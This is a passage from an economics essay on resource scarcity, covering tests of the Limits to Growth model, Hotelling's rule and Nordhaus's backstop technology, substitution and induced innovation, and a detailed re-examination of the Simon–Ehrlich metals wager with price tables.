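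The later model did badly on at least one part of the record. In the main scenario of *Beyond the Limits*, as Nordhaus describes it, food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades, while industrial output per person peaks around 2010 and then falls by about 4% a year. Farmers now harvest more grain per person than in 1994, and world industrial output per person has grown since 2010. The authors could answer that these dates were never predictions, but each recalibration has moved the peak later, as happened with the forecasts of American oil.

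Defenders of the model are now looking for signs of the turning point. A commentary on Resilience dates the fall in industrial output to the mid-2020s and the fall in population to the mid-2030s. World industrial output was still growing in 2025. *Limits to Growth Update*, a newsletter, describes a test by Berndt Warm, who used motor vehicle production as a measure of industrial output and found growth slowing. Vehicle production is a poor measure, since it can level off when people in rich countries already own cars or when cars last longer.

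A better test of the standard run would track the share of the world's capital that goes into extracting resources, since industry collapses in that scenario because the share keeps growing. Statisticians can measure it directly, without choosing a stand-in for "pollution" or guessing how much is underground. Mining and drilling made up less than 3% of American output in 1979, near the height of the oil crisis. If the standard run were right, the share of investment going into mines and wells would rise steeply and keep rising, even after high prices had brought new supplies to market.

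## How prices respond to scarcity, and whether they bring forth new technology

Most economists who attacked *The Limits to Growth* had the same mechanism in mind. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and the higher price leads people to use less of it, find more of it or replace it. Neumayer calls this "the resource optimists' creed". He thinks the logic is sound but doubts that anyone can know how far it will hold.

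### What a higher price does

Suppose several large copper mines close and the price doubles. Manufacturers that can switch quickly do so, for example to aluminium cable or plastic pipe. Scrap dealers pay more, so more demolition crews strip out old wiring. Mines start treating rock they had been leaving on waste heaps, because the copper in it now covers the cost of processing. Companies also drill for new deposits, though a new mine can take more than ten years to open. Over a longer period, engineers have a reason to design products that need less copper or none. Each of these responses pushes the price back down.

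How far the price has to rise depends on how quickly people can respond. Suppose a 1% rise cuts use by *a*% and raises supply from elsewhere by *b*%. If a share *c* of the supply disappears, the price must rise by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-c}\right)^{1/(a+b)}$$

If supply falls by 10% and *a* + *b* is 0.2, as it might be in the first few months, the price rises by 69%. If *a* + *b* has grown to 1 after ten years, the price rises by only 11%. The oil embargo of 1973 was a real case of about this size. According to Nordhaus (1973), in *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, world output that November was about 10% below its earlier level. The price roughly quadrupled, which implies an *a* + *b* of only 0.08 in the formula. Panic buying and the exporters' power over prices probably explain part of the rise, but drivers and oil companies clearly could not do much in a few months.

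Recycling can greatly extend the supply of a metal. If people recover half of it after each use, one ton eventually provides as much use as two, and if they recover 90%, as much as ten. Neumayer accepts that complete recycling is physically possible with unlimited energy, but the cost would probably become prohibitive as the recovery rate approached 100%. Fuel can't be recycled this way because burning it disperses the energy too widely to recover economically.

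In 1972 the Oxford economist Wilfred Beckerman argued that economies can find substitutes for scarce materials. He joked that growth had so far continued without Beckermonium, an imaginary product named after his grandfather, who had failed to discover it. People want wiring and cans, not copper and tin, and bauxite became a resource only when chemists learned to make aluminium from it. The argument works well for a metal with several substitutes, but is much weaker for energy, which every process needs, and for phosphorus, which every crop needs.

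### Hotelling's rule

In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling worked out how the price of a finite resource should move over time. Conservationists were arguing that private owners would use up minerals too fast, so he asked what an owner would do to maximize profit.

Ore in the ground pays no interest, so an owner gains by keeping it only if its value rises. Suppose a ton of ore sells for $100 more than it costs to extract, and the interest rate is 5%. An owner who expects this margin to be less than $105 next year earns more by selling now and banking the money. But if many owners do that, today's price falls and next year's rises, because less ore is left. If they expect more than $105, they hold ore back, which has the opposite effect. Owners will sell some ore now and keep some for later only if the margin, called the scarcity rent, rises at the interest rate, a condition known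 as Hotelling's rule.

Hotelling concluded that competing owners would use up a mineral at the best rate for society. That holds if the interest rate reflects how much society cares about the future, and if owners pay all the costs they cause.

The price is the extraction cost plus the rent, so it rises slowly while the rent is a small part of it. Nordhaus's example has an interest rate of 10% and a rent that starts at 5% of the price.

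| Years from now | Extraction cost | Scarcity rent | Price | Rise over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 100 | |
| 10 | 95 | 13 | 108 | 8% |
| 20 | 95 | 34 | 129 | 19% |
| 30 | 95 | 87 | 182 | 42% |
| 40 | 95 | 226 | 321 | 76% |
| 50 | 95 | 587 | 682 | 112% |

He warned that "the run-up of prices can be a big surprise". A company that builds a plant in year 20, expecting prices to keep rising as they have so far, will find its fuel costing more than five times as much thirty years later.

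Real mines also get poorer as companies use up the best ore. *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (Livernois 2009), a review of the research, explains that rent then rises more slowly than the interest rate and may even fall. Mining stops when the next ton costs more to extract than anyone will pay, leaving plenty of poor ore in the ground. Jevons expected British coal mining to end the same way.

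### Nordhaus's backstop

Hotelling's rule gives the rate at which rent rises but not its starting level. Nordhaus determined that level using the idea of a backstop technology, an expensive substitute with a practically unlimited resource base.

In his simplest version, oil costs nothing to extract and a nuclear plant can supply any amount of energy at a price *p*. Nobody will pay more than *p* for oil. The price must also reach *p* just as the last oil goes. If it got there earlier, buyers would switch and leave some owners with oil they could no longer sell at a profit. If the oil ran out while it was still cheaper than *p*, anyone who had kept a few barrels back would make a sudden gain, so owners would keep more back. Working backwards from that date at the interest rate *r* gives today's rent:

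$$\text{rent today} = p\,e^{-rT}$$

Here *T* is the number of years the oil will last, or the stock divided by yearly use. If the rent is now a tenth of the backstop price and the interest rate is 10%, *rT* is 2.3 and the oil will last 23 years. If drillers then double the stock, *T* becomes 46 years and the rent falls to a hundredth of the backstop price.

| Stock of oil | Years it lasts | Rent today, as a share of the backstop price |
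|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 11.5 | 32% |
| As now | 23 | 10% |
| Twice as much | 46 | 1% |
| Three times as much | 69 | 0.1% |

A large discovery can therefore wipe out most of the rent at once, and a resource that will last sixty years has almost none.

The rent also depends heavily on the interest rate. Nordhaus built a much larger model to find the cheapest way to supply energy to the non-communist world for 200 years. In it, the rent on undrilled American oil was zero at 10% interest, about 80 cents a barrel at 5%, $12 at 1% and $20 at zero. Rents can therefore be low because owners discount the future heavily or because the resource is plentiful.

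At Nordhaus's preferred rate of 10%, the 1970 rents were only 18 cents a barrel for Middle Eastern oil and 7 cents a ton for deep-mined coal in the eastern United States. In the model, the price of crude oil in the United States was $1.20 a barrel, but the actual price was $3.23. Nordhaus attributed the gap to import quotas and limits on domestic output, so scarcity had little to do with it.

Nordhaus called the existing market "an unreliable means of pricing and allocating" exhaustible resources. Hotelling's result assumes that people can trade oil for delivery decades ahead and insure against events such as a failed reactor programme, and almost none of those markets existed. Without them, someone who buys an oilfield to resell next year cares only whether its value will rise by 10% by then. Almost any starting price is consistent with that for a while, even one that includes no rent. Few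 investors have reason to check whether decades of consumption at those prices would match the oil in the ground. Nordhaus also worried about instability. When prices rise quickly, owners may expect further rises and hold oil back, which raises prices again. Oil futures have traded in New York since 1983, but most of the trade is in contracts for the next year or two.

In early 1974 he worked through the case of Middle Eastern oil, which was then worth about $7 a barrel at the well. He calculated that leaving it in the ground until 1980 made sense only if the price would be at least $13.50 by then, and leaving it until 1990 only if the price would be $35. He doubted that any country would get $35 in 1990. Unadjusted for inflation, oil averaged about $35 a barrel in 1980, after the Iranian revolution, and about $24 in 1990. Owners who waited until 1980 therefore did very well, but those who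 waited until 1990 lost a great deal.

Nordhaus chose as his backstop the breeder reactor, which makes fuel from the common form of uranium that ordinary reactors mostly can't use. He estimated that current petroleum resources could keep cars running for perhaps seventy years, and that electricity from breeders could do so for about 100 million years. In his cheapest plan, ordinary reactors would take over American electricity from about 2000, and breeders would begin to replace them from about 2020. Coal and shale would supply liquid fuel until 2120, when everything would run on nuclear electricity and hydrogen.

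Ordinary reactors came earlier than that, but their growth stalled. The United States had more than a hundred by 1990, but costs soared and it has built very few since. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the 1990s and is now about 9%. Neumayer cites a finding that many reports of the early 1970s overestimated nuclear output in the mid-1990s by a factor of six. Only a handful of breeders are running, most of them in Russia and China.

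Nordhaus was right that a backstop technology would matter, but he picked the wrong one. He left out solar power because the equipment cost perhaps a hundred times as much as a conventional power station. The price of solar panels has since fallen by more than 99%, and they now produce roughly as much electricity as all the world's nuclear reactors.

In his model, the mistake hardly affected prices in 1970. Making every technology still in development a hundred times more expensive raised the price of refined petroleum by less than 10%. This reassured him because it suggested that pessimism about technology could not explain expensive oil. But it also means that today's prices would barely change if the backstop were never going to arrive.

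### How well Hotelling's rule fits

If extraction costs stay the same, Hotelling's rule implies that real prices rise. For most minerals, they did not rise steadily over the twentieth century. Margaret Slade proposed in 1982 that better technology lowers prices until depletion raises them again, and she fitted U-shaped curves to eleven metals and fuels. Other economists got different results when they added more years or allowed for breaks such as the world wars. In a 2006 study that Livernois treats as the state of the art, Junsoo Lee, John List and Mark Strazicich found more falling than rising trends up to 1990, interrupted by sudden jumps in both directions, and no pattern common to all eleven resources.

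Extraction costs change, so a better test is to examine the rent itself. Robert Cairns estimated that rent made up no more than 5% of the value of Canadian nickel. Nickel sold for well above its extraction cost, but Gregory Ellis and Robert Halvorsen later attributed most of that margin to the market power of Inco, the company that dominated world supply. Scott Farrow tested the rule using confidential monthly records from one underground mine for 1975 to 1981. If the rule held, one figure in his equation should have matched the interest rate, but it repeatedly came out negative. Denise Young then studied fourteen Canadian copper mines and found that their behaviour did not fit the rule either.

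The market value of reserves offers another check on whether rent rises at the interest rate. If it does, a barrel for sale in twenty years is worth as much today as one for sale now, so an oilfield should be worth its barrels multiplied by today's price net of costs. Adelman found that oil reserves sold for about half that, and Cairns and Graham Davis found about 70% for gold. Part of the reason is that underground pressure limits how fast owners can pump oil, so they can't sell whenever they like, as David White pointed out about American oil in 1919.

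The rule has done better with old-growth timber than with minerals. Livernois and two colleagues tested it on forests in the American Pacific Northwest, where the trees are several hundred years old and can't be replaced in a human lifetime. Logging companies bid at auction for the right to cut them, and the winning bid is a fair measure of the rent. The bids rose as the rule predicts for an interest rate of 8.6%, which is believable, but they varied so much that the test could easily have missed a real violation.

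People knew roughly how much old-growth forest was left and didn't expect to discover more, whereas mineral owners keep having to revise their estimates. In 1987 the USGS estimated at most a 5% chance that the world had 222 billion or more barrels of oil left to discover and develop. By 2008, according to Livernois, the world had pumped another 478 billion barrels and still had proved reserves of over 1,000 billion. Under the backstop formula, surprises of that size would repeatedly lower the rent.

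Livernois simulated a hundred periods of prices that followed Hotelling's rule exactly, then added falling costs, four unexpected discoveries and some random noise. An economist would have found no sign of the rule in the first fifty or sixty periods, and the price turned clearly upward only later.

This defence also makes the rule very hard to refute. Neumayer quotes the economists Landis MacKellar and Daniel Vining, who thought that almost any path of prices in the last century could fit the theory. Livernois does not want to abandon the rule, because any owner who thinks about the future must weigh selling now against selling later. But he concludes that scarcity rent may have been "the least important determinant of price so far", behind technology, discoveries and market power.

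Richard Norgaard, an ecological economist, doubted that prices could measure scarcity at all. He argued that a price shows what traders believe, and that we can't tell whether they are well informed without first knowing how scarce the resource is. That goes a little too far. Owners have good reason to find out, since they would lose money by selling cheaply if the resource were to run short within twenty years. Low rents are therefore decent evidence about the next few decades, but almost none about the end of the century, because the formula discounts distant dates.

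### Can capital replace resources?

In papers from 1974, Robert Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal also examined whether an economy with a finite stock of some resource and no backstop could maintain its consumption forever. The answer depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution between the resource and capital, which measures how easily machines and buildings can replace the resource.

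If the elasticity is below one, each ton of the resource can yield only so much output however many machines people add. A finite stock then gives a finite total, and output must eventually fall to zero unless technology keeps saving more of the resource. If the elasticity is above one, factories can run on no resources at all, which is physically impossible. The interesting case is an elasticity of exactly one, where output is

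$$Y = K^{\alpha} R^{\beta}$$

with *K* for capital, *R* for yearly resource use, and a fixed workforce. As in Nordhaus's 1992 model, α and β are the shares of income that go to capital and to the resource.

Solow's result takes only a few steps. Suppose that people keep output constant and add the same amount of new capital every year, equal to a fraction *i* of the capital they began with. After *t* years capital is 1 + *it* times its original size, and the resource use needed to produce the same output has fallen to

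$$R_t = R_0\,(1+it)^{-\alpha/\beta}$$

Adding this up over all future years gives a finite total, *R*₀/[*i*(α/β − 1)], if α is larger than β, and an infinite one otherwise. A finite stock can therefore last forever if capital earns a larger share of income than the resource does. The table uses an *i* of 2%.

| Capital's share divided by the resource's share | Stock needed for ever (years of today's use) |
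|---|---|
| 4 | 17 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 100 |
| 1 or less | No finite stock is enough |

Solow and others put the ratio as high as four. Stiglitz added technical progress and a growing population. Income per head can then hold steady if productivity grows at least as fast as the population growth rate multiplied by the resource's share of income. If that share is 5% and the population grows 1% a year, productivity needs to grow only 0.05% a year.

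Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-born economist, and his former student Herman Daly thought this ignored physics. In their view, workers and machines turn materials into products but cannot replace the materials. Daly compared Solow's economy to a recipe that replaces the ingredients with more cooks and a bigger kitchen. In the top row of the table, people use only a sixteenth as much of the resource once capital has doubled, and a ten-thousandth once it is ten times as large. If the products contain any of the resource, at some point they would weigh more than what went into them.

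Neumayer accepts that the formula breaks down as resource use approaches zero. Stiglitz replied to the critics in 1997 that nobody should take that limit literally, because economists use such models to think about the next fifty or sixty years. That use is reasonable, but it gives up most of the original claim, which was about consumption lasting for ever.

Georgescu-Roegen went too far as well. He wrote that every car built today means fewer ploughshares for some future generation, because the universe is steadily running down. Neumayer answers that the earth receives a constant supply of energy from the sun, roughly a thousand times what people use. With enough energy, people could in principle recycle any material, as Georgescu-Roegen later conceded. So both sides' conclusions for the next few centuries depend largely on whether renewable energy is cheap enough, an engineering question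 that can't be settled with the production function or the laws of thermodynamics.

The data also do not settle how easily capital replaces energy. Neumayer lists ten studies, in which a positive number means that businesses use more capital when energy gets more expensive and a negative number means they use less. The results range from −3.8 for the United States in 1971 to 2.3 for Australia between 1946 and 1975. Studies that compare countries tend to find that capital replaces energy, while studies of one country over time more often find that it does not. This is perhaps because countries with expensive fuel have had decades to build different machines.

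### Do high prices cause invention?

If people do get by with less of a resource over the long run, new technology may be much of the reason. In 1932 the British economist John Hicks proposed that when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it, which economists call induced innovation. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because prices, government research and public worry about shortages often rise together.

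*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994. Popp sorted them by application date, which follows research spending closely, and measured energy patents as a share of all patents so that general changes in how often inventors apply would not affect the result. He also counted how often later patents cited earlier ones, as a sign of how useful existing knowledge was to inventors.

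The long-run elasticity was 0.354, so a 10% rise in energy prices eventually leads to about 3.5% more patents in these fields, with half of the effect arriving within about four years and 90% within about twelve. A fourfold price rise, like oil's in 1973–74, would eventually lead to about 63% more patents. Solar patenting responded far more than the average. Inventors applied for 10 solar patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. The oil embargo began only in October 1973, so the early part of that rise probably had other causes.

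Patenting in most of the fields peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices peaked in 1981. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, a review of his own work, argues that inventors had used up the best ideas, since later energy patents were less likely to attract citations. His result depends on this citation measure, because the estimated effect of prices turned negative when he replaced it with a simple time trend. Popp's explanation that a steady trend can't capture a burst of research and its exhaustion is a good one, but a sceptic could fairly ask for evidence that doesn't rely on citations.

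Other studies also link higher energy prices to more invention. Ley, Stucki and Woerter combined patents with industry energy prices in 18 rich countries over 30 years. They found that when energy prices had been 10% higher over the previous five years, industries produced 3.4% more green inventions, almost exactly Popp's figure. In *Fueling the innovative process*, Joseph Crabb and Daniel Johnson found a similar response in American car patents.

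An increase in patents does not necessarily reduce fuel use by much. Popp also estimated how new technology affected energy use in 13 energy-intensive industries. After a price rise, about a third of the reduction in energy use came from inventions that the rise had induced, and the rest came from switching to existing methods.

In 2021, John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson studied data for the whole American economy since the late 1940s. They assumed that output comes from fossil energy and a combination of capital and labour, and worked out how efficiently the economy must have used each to match the recorded prices and quantities. In the short run they found almost no substitution between the two. When the price of oil jumped, businesses went on using nearly the same amount of fuel for each unit of output. But energy-saving technology, which had improved slowly before 1973, improved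 much faster once the oil shocks hit, so over longer periods the economy could substitute away from energy. Progress in saving capital and labour tended to slow when progress in saving energy sped up, which suggests that researchers moved from one to the other.

American energy use per dollar of output fell by about half a percent a year between 1950 and 1973 and by about 2% a year afterwards. The break is easy to see without a model, but it is less certain that technology explains it, as the model implies. When short-run substitution is close to zero, the model's estimate of energy-saving technology is almost the same as output per unit of energy, which also rises when a country makes less steel and sells more software. Neumayer describes an earlier study by Robert Kaufmann, who attributed most of the change to shifts in the kinds of fuel used and the kinds of goods people bought.

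Long-lived equipment helps explain why the response is so slow. In Casey's (2017) model, a machine's energy needs are fixed once it is built, so a higher energy price affects only new machines. Even existing technologies spread gradually. American builders installed more insulation in new homes when energy prices rose, but the cost of installing it mattered more to them.

The most convincing test of whether scarcity causes innovation comes from cotton. Before the American Civil War, Britain bought about four-fifths of its raw cotton from the United States. The war cut off that supply, and mills had to use Indian cotton, which was dirtier, had shorter fibres and was harder to separate from its seeds. Because British inventors had not caused the war, it worked almost like an experiment. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, found that the shift led inventors to develop new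 technologies for Indian cotton. As these came into use, the price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton recovered to its pre-war level, even though much more of it was on the market.

These inventors made the plentiful input, Indian cotton, more useful rather than trying to save the scarce one, American cotton. That fits the theory of Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, that the direction of research depends on how easily one input can replace another. Indian cotton was a reasonable replacement for American cotton, so improving machines for it was profitable. In 1973 it was profitable to save fuel because nothing could replace it quickly. Scarcity seems to have prompted invention in both cases, but of different kinds.

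In *Induced innovation, inventors and the energy transition* (2023, published in an American Economic Association journal in 2025), Dugoua and Gerarden studied which inventors respond to energy prices. They used the shale boom, which made natural gas much cheaper in North America than elsewhere because gas is expensive to ship across oceans. Higher gas prices led to more clean-energy patents, mainly from inventors who already worked in the field, while newcomers responded less. A sudden shortage can therefore redirect the experts a country already has, but it does little in the medium term to create new ones.

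### Public research, and inventions that scarcity did not cause

Governments also increase research when energy is expensive, so it is hard to attribute new technology to prices alone. In a draft of his study, Popp (1999) tried to separate the effects of prices and government research. He left out patents held by government agencies and used the president's party to isolate changes in federal funding unrelated to current prices.

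Even when prices are right, companies probably do less research than would be worthwhile for society, because much of the benefit goes to other businesses. In the 13 industries Popp studied, the typical energy patent saved about $14.5 million in the long run, while companies spent an average of $2.25 million on research per patent. According to ITIF's *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019), a think tank's review of the evidence, correcting prices is not enough, and support for research often leads to both inventions and lower costs later. Solar power is an example. American space and energy programmes paid for early panels, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, and Chinese factories, often with state support, made panels on a huge scale. The 1973 rise in oil prices encouraged the technology's development, but panels kept getting cheaper even though oil was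 cheap for most of the years between 1986 and 2003.

Some of the largest changes in resource use had little to do with scarcity. Between 1929 and 1968, coal use per American fell by almost half, while petroleum use rose by about 160% and natural gas use rose twelvefold. Yet coal was still plentiful. Nordhaus's figures put the world's recoverable coal at nearly eight times its recoverable oil, measured by energy. The real price of coal at the American mine also fell by a quarter between 1950 and 1960. People switched to oil because it is liquid and easy to carry in a vehicle, and to gas because it burns cleanly and needs no shovelling.

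This complicates the optimists' argument as well as the pessimists'. Jevons went wrong partly because he looked for substitutes that people would adopt once coal became expensive, but the ones that replaced it succeeded while coal was still cheap. If an invention like the diesel engine did not depend on scarcity, its success is not evidence that scarcity will produce others.

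## The Simon–Ehrlich wager and resource prices from 1900 to 2026

The economist Julian Simon thought that more people produce more ideas, so raw materials get cheaper in the long run even as a growing population uses more of them. In 1980 he bet on this against Paul Ehrlich, and ten years later he won. How much the result proves is still disputed, because the outcome depends on which years and metals are chosen and how prices are adjusted for inflation.

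### Simon's theory

Simon, who taught business at the University of Maryland, set out his view in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), whose title refers to human ingenuity. In *Luck or insight*, published by Human Progress, a website that defends Simon's view, Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy explain that he, like most economists, expected a price jump to prompt responses including recycling and new substitutes.

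Simon went further and expected the price to end up lower than before the shortage, because the new methods and substitutes stay in use after the shortage ends. The usual argument about markets explains why a price comes back down but not how far. Whether it falls below its starting point depends on whether better methods reduce production costs more than poorer ore raises them.

Simon wrote in *Why Are Material-Technical Resource Forecasts So Often Wrong*, a chapter of the book's 1996 edition, that heavy use leaves less good ore, which raises the price, but also leads to more exploration and better methods, which lower it. He would "guess" that the second effect is stronger. His theory depends on this guess, and his main evidence for it was the long record of falling prices.

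In the same chapter, Simon also attacked forecasts that start from the tons in the ground. He argued that nobody knows how much copper the earth contains because nobody has needed to find out, and that people could not even agree whether to count the copper dissolved in the sea. He thought of copper as something people make, like paper clips, using time, capital and materials. To forecast prices, he looked at the trend as far back as the data go and extended it unless there was a good reason to expect a change. This is a reasonable place to start, but von Foerster's population equation also extended a very long trend, and it failed when parents began having fewer children.

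Simon's most disputed claim was that resources are not finite in any economic sense. In support, he quoted a more careful 1976 source, in which H. E. Goeller, of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Alvin Weinberg, its former director, argued that society could live on nearly inexhaustible materials such as glass, cement, iron and aluminium with little loss of living standards. They made exceptions for phosphorus, a few trace elements that crops need, and fossil fuels. They concluded that living standards would then depend mainly on the cost of energy.

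### The terms and the result

Ehrlich once said he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. Simon replied in *Social Science Quarterly* by offering to bet $10,000 that the cost of "non-government-controlled raw materials" would not rise in the long run. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted, and Simon then cut the stake to $1,000.

Ehrlich's group chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper bought $200 worth of each at September 1980 prices. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they cost less. The group could lose at most $1,000 in 1980 money, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. The contract would be void if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. Iraq had invaded Kuwait seven weeks earlier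 and American troops were already in Saudi Arabia, but the fighting did not begin until January 1991.

In October 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07. *Luck or skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) and *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) state that all five metals had become cheaper even before prices were adjusted for inflation. The annual averages in the USGS's *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* (2013) show that only three had.

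| Metal | 1980 | 1990 | Change in dollars | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper ($ per pound) | 1.01 | 1.23 | +22% | −23% |
| Nickel ($ per pound) | 2.96 | 4.02 | +36% | −14% |
| Chromium metal ($ per metric ton) | 7,682 | 6,575 | −14% | −46% |
| Tin ($ per pound) | 8.46 | 3.86 | −54% | −71% |
| Tungsten concentrate ($ per short ton unit) | about 130 | 31 (late in the year) | −76% | −85% |

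A short ton unit is 20 pounds of tungsten oxide. Consumer prices rose by 59% over the decade, so copper and nickel became cheaper in real terms even though their nominal prices rose.

Accounts of the cheque also differ. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) treats $576 as the fall in the value of the $1,000 basket, which would be 58%. Pooley and Tupy put the fall at 36%, which fits if the cheque was in 1990 dollars. The basket would have had to cost about $1,580 in 1990 to keep up with inflation, and a fall of $576, or 36%, would bring that down to about $1,000.

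The USGS figures support the 36% estimate. If the basket had lost 58%, it would have sold for about $670 in 1990 dollars. But at that year's average prices, the copper and nickel alone would have brought about $515, and the tin and chromium another $260. So the five metals together cost nearly as much in dollars in 1990 as in 1980, and most or all of Simon's winnings came from inflation.

### Why the five metals got cheaper

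The price of copper fell partly because of a new extraction method, which the Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* gives as the main reason. Miners pile up ore or old waste rock and trickle weak acid through it to dissolve the copper. A solvent then separates the copper from the liquid, and an electric current deposits it as nearly pure metal, with no need for a smelter. An Arizona mine was using the method by 1968, but it spread widely in the 1980s. Telephone companies were also starting to replace copper cable with glass fibre, another example of the kind of change Simon had in mind.

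People found new supplies of tin and substitutes for it much as Simon expected, but the high price that prompted them came from a cartel, the International Tin Council, and had little to do with depletion. Since 1956 the council, a body of producing and consuming countries, had bought tin when the price was low and sold it when the price was high. In the early 1980s it bought heavily with borrowed money to keep the price up. The high price attracted new producers, and Brazil grew from a minor supplier to the producer of about a quarter of the world's tin by the end of the decade. Meanwhile packaging makers switched to aluminium and plastic. The council reached its credit limit in October 1985, the London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin for about three years, and the price fell by more than half in five months.

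Tungsten's price fell the most of the metals in the wager, mainly because China was exporting more and more of it at low prices, and innovation had little to do with the drop. The price kept falling from 1988 to 1990 even though Western factories were using plenty of tungsten. In 1991 the US government ruled that Chinese tungsten ore was selling below fair value and imposed a duty of 151%.

The starting date also helped Simon. Between 1960 and 1980, real prices had risen by about 12% for copper, 38% for chromium metal and 44% for nickel, and the real price of tin had tripled. Ehrlich was extrapolating from this twenty-year trend, much as Simon was from a longer one. Prices then slumped during the deep recession of 1981 and 1982.

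Ehrlich said afterwards that "the bet doesn't mean anything," according to a column by Donella Meadows, one of the *Limits to Growth* team. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports that all is well as he passes the tenth floor. He still thought the metals would eventually get more expensive, but he was more worried about the planet's ability to absorb damage. Simon offered a second bet of up to $20,000 on any resources and any dates, which Ehrlich refused. In 1995 Ehrlich made a counter-offer to bet on environmental trends, and Simon refused.

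### Was Simon lucky?

Kiel and colleagues reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. They put equal amounts of money into the five metals and corrected for inflation with the consumer price index. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. With 25-year periods, he would have won 59.5%. The decade of the actual bet, which began in 1980, was among the 15 worst for him.

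The study shows that a single decade proves little, but its 99 bets are weaker evidence for Ehrlich's side than their number might suggest, because they overlap. The bet starting in 1980 shares nine of its ten years with the one starting in 1981, and the whole period contains only ten separate decades. Six wins for Ehrlich in those ten would hardly be surprising, since a fair coin gives at least six heads in ten tosses 38% of the time. The data also end in 2008, near the top of a boom, and the period from 1998 to 2008 gave Ehrlich his best result.

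Equal stakes also favour the person betting on a rise, because a price can triple but can't fall by more than 100%. Suppose two metals triple in price and three fall to a third of theirs. The $1,000 basket is then worth $1,400, and Ehrlich wins $400 even though most of the metals became much cheaper.

A rough calculation suggests how much this matters. Suppose that real metal prices have no trend, and that about two-thirds of the time a metal ends a decade between 39% cheaper and 65% dearer. (The range is even in proportional terms, since a fall of 39% cancels a rise of 65%.) If price changes follow the usual bell curve on a proportional scale, with a spread σ of 0.5, the average result is

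$$e^{\sigma^2/2} = e^{0.125} \approx 1.13$$

which is a gain of about 13%. Ehrlich would then win between 58% and 66% of the bets, depending on how closely the five metals move together. Those figures are very close to what Kiel and colleagues found. So their results are about what we should expect if metal prices were neither rising nor falling, which is bad news for both men's theories.

Later finance research has the same limitation. In *Better lucky than good* (2022), Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski treated Simon as an investor who had sold Ehrlich's metals short, so that he profited if their prices fell. According to a blog post about the study, *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), their simulations of repeated bets gave Simon only a 37% chance of winning. They also found that Ehrlich would still have lost in 1990 with a broader set of resources,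 though perhaps by a few hundred dollars less. On this evidence, Simon was right to expect to win that decade only if he knew something that past prices didn't show.

Pooley and Tupy reran the bet from 1900 to 2019 using prices relative to wages, and Simon won 54.2% of the time. When they also applied the war clause by dropping the years in which the United States was fighting, he won 69.9%. The first result is a fair alternative to the one by Kiel and colleagues. The second is much less convincing because they count the War on Terror as a war, which excludes years of the 2000s commodity boom, when Ehrlich would have done well.

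Simon lost one bet on prices. In 1996 he wagered $1,000 with David South, a forestry professor at Auburn University in Alabama, that the real price of pine timber would fall over five years. The price rose, and Simon paid in 1997, a year before he died. One small bet shows little, but timber was an awkward choice for him because it had been the exception to falling costs in the best-known early study of resource costs.

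### The long record of costs and prices

Barnett and Morse's *Scarcity and Growth* (1963) tracked the labour and capital needed to produce raw materials in the United States between 1870 and 1957.

| Industry | Labour and capital per unit, 1870–1900 (1929 = 100) | 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 132 | 61 |
| Minerals | 210 | 47 |
| Fishing | 200 | 18 |
| Forestry | 59 | 90 |

Costs fell steeply in every sector except forestry, where they rose by about half, mostly before 1919. The fall in mineral costs is impressive because miners were working poorer ore by 1957. But Barnett and Morse left out the cost of fuel, and a good part of the saving came from replacing workers with machines that burned it. Their data also cover only one country, during a period when it was opening up new land and mines.

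In a 1974 paper, Nordhaus calculated that copper cost nearly eight times as much relative to hourly wages in 1900 as in 1970, and crude oil about ten times as much. By this measure, most of the minerals he listed were cheaper in 1970 than at any earlier date in his table, but copper had been about a fifth cheaper in 1960.

These declines reflect rising wages as much as improvements in mining. Pooley and Tupy report that the dollar price of the five metals rose about thirtyfold between 1900 and 2019, while the hourly pay of American manual workers rose more than 230-fold. An hour's work therefore bought about eight times as much metal. But consumer prices also rose about thirtyfold, so the real price of the metals hardly changed, and they became cheaper for workers at roughly the same pace as other goods.

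Our World in Data also finds that recent real prices are close to those of 1900, with chromium perhaps the exception. In its single-decade comparisons for each metal, Simon and Ehrlich would each have won about half the time. The author, Hannah Ritchie, still sides with Simon, because the world now produces about 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel. That growth is the strongest point in his favour, because flat prices would mean little if demand had been flat too. A neo-Malthusian in 1900 who knew how much metal the next century would use would surely have expected much higher prices.

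The flat price depends on adjusting for inflation with the consumer price index, however, which most economists think has overstated inflation because it is slow to account for new and improved products. If it overstated inflation by one percentage point a year for a century, a price that looks flat would actually have risen to 2.7 times its starting level. Prices measured relative to wages avoid this problem because they need only a price and a wage.

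The widest set of prices comes from the economist David Jacks, whose index covers 42 commodities, including crops and fuels. Kirchner used it to extend the bet to 2024. The index was lower that year than in 1980, though of the metals in the bet, copper and chromium were higher. Jacks's data leave out tungsten, so Kirchner used a separate series for it through 2019. If the bet had started in 1900, only copper and nickel would have been cheaper by 2024. Jacks finds a modest upward trend in prices since 1950, with long swings around it.

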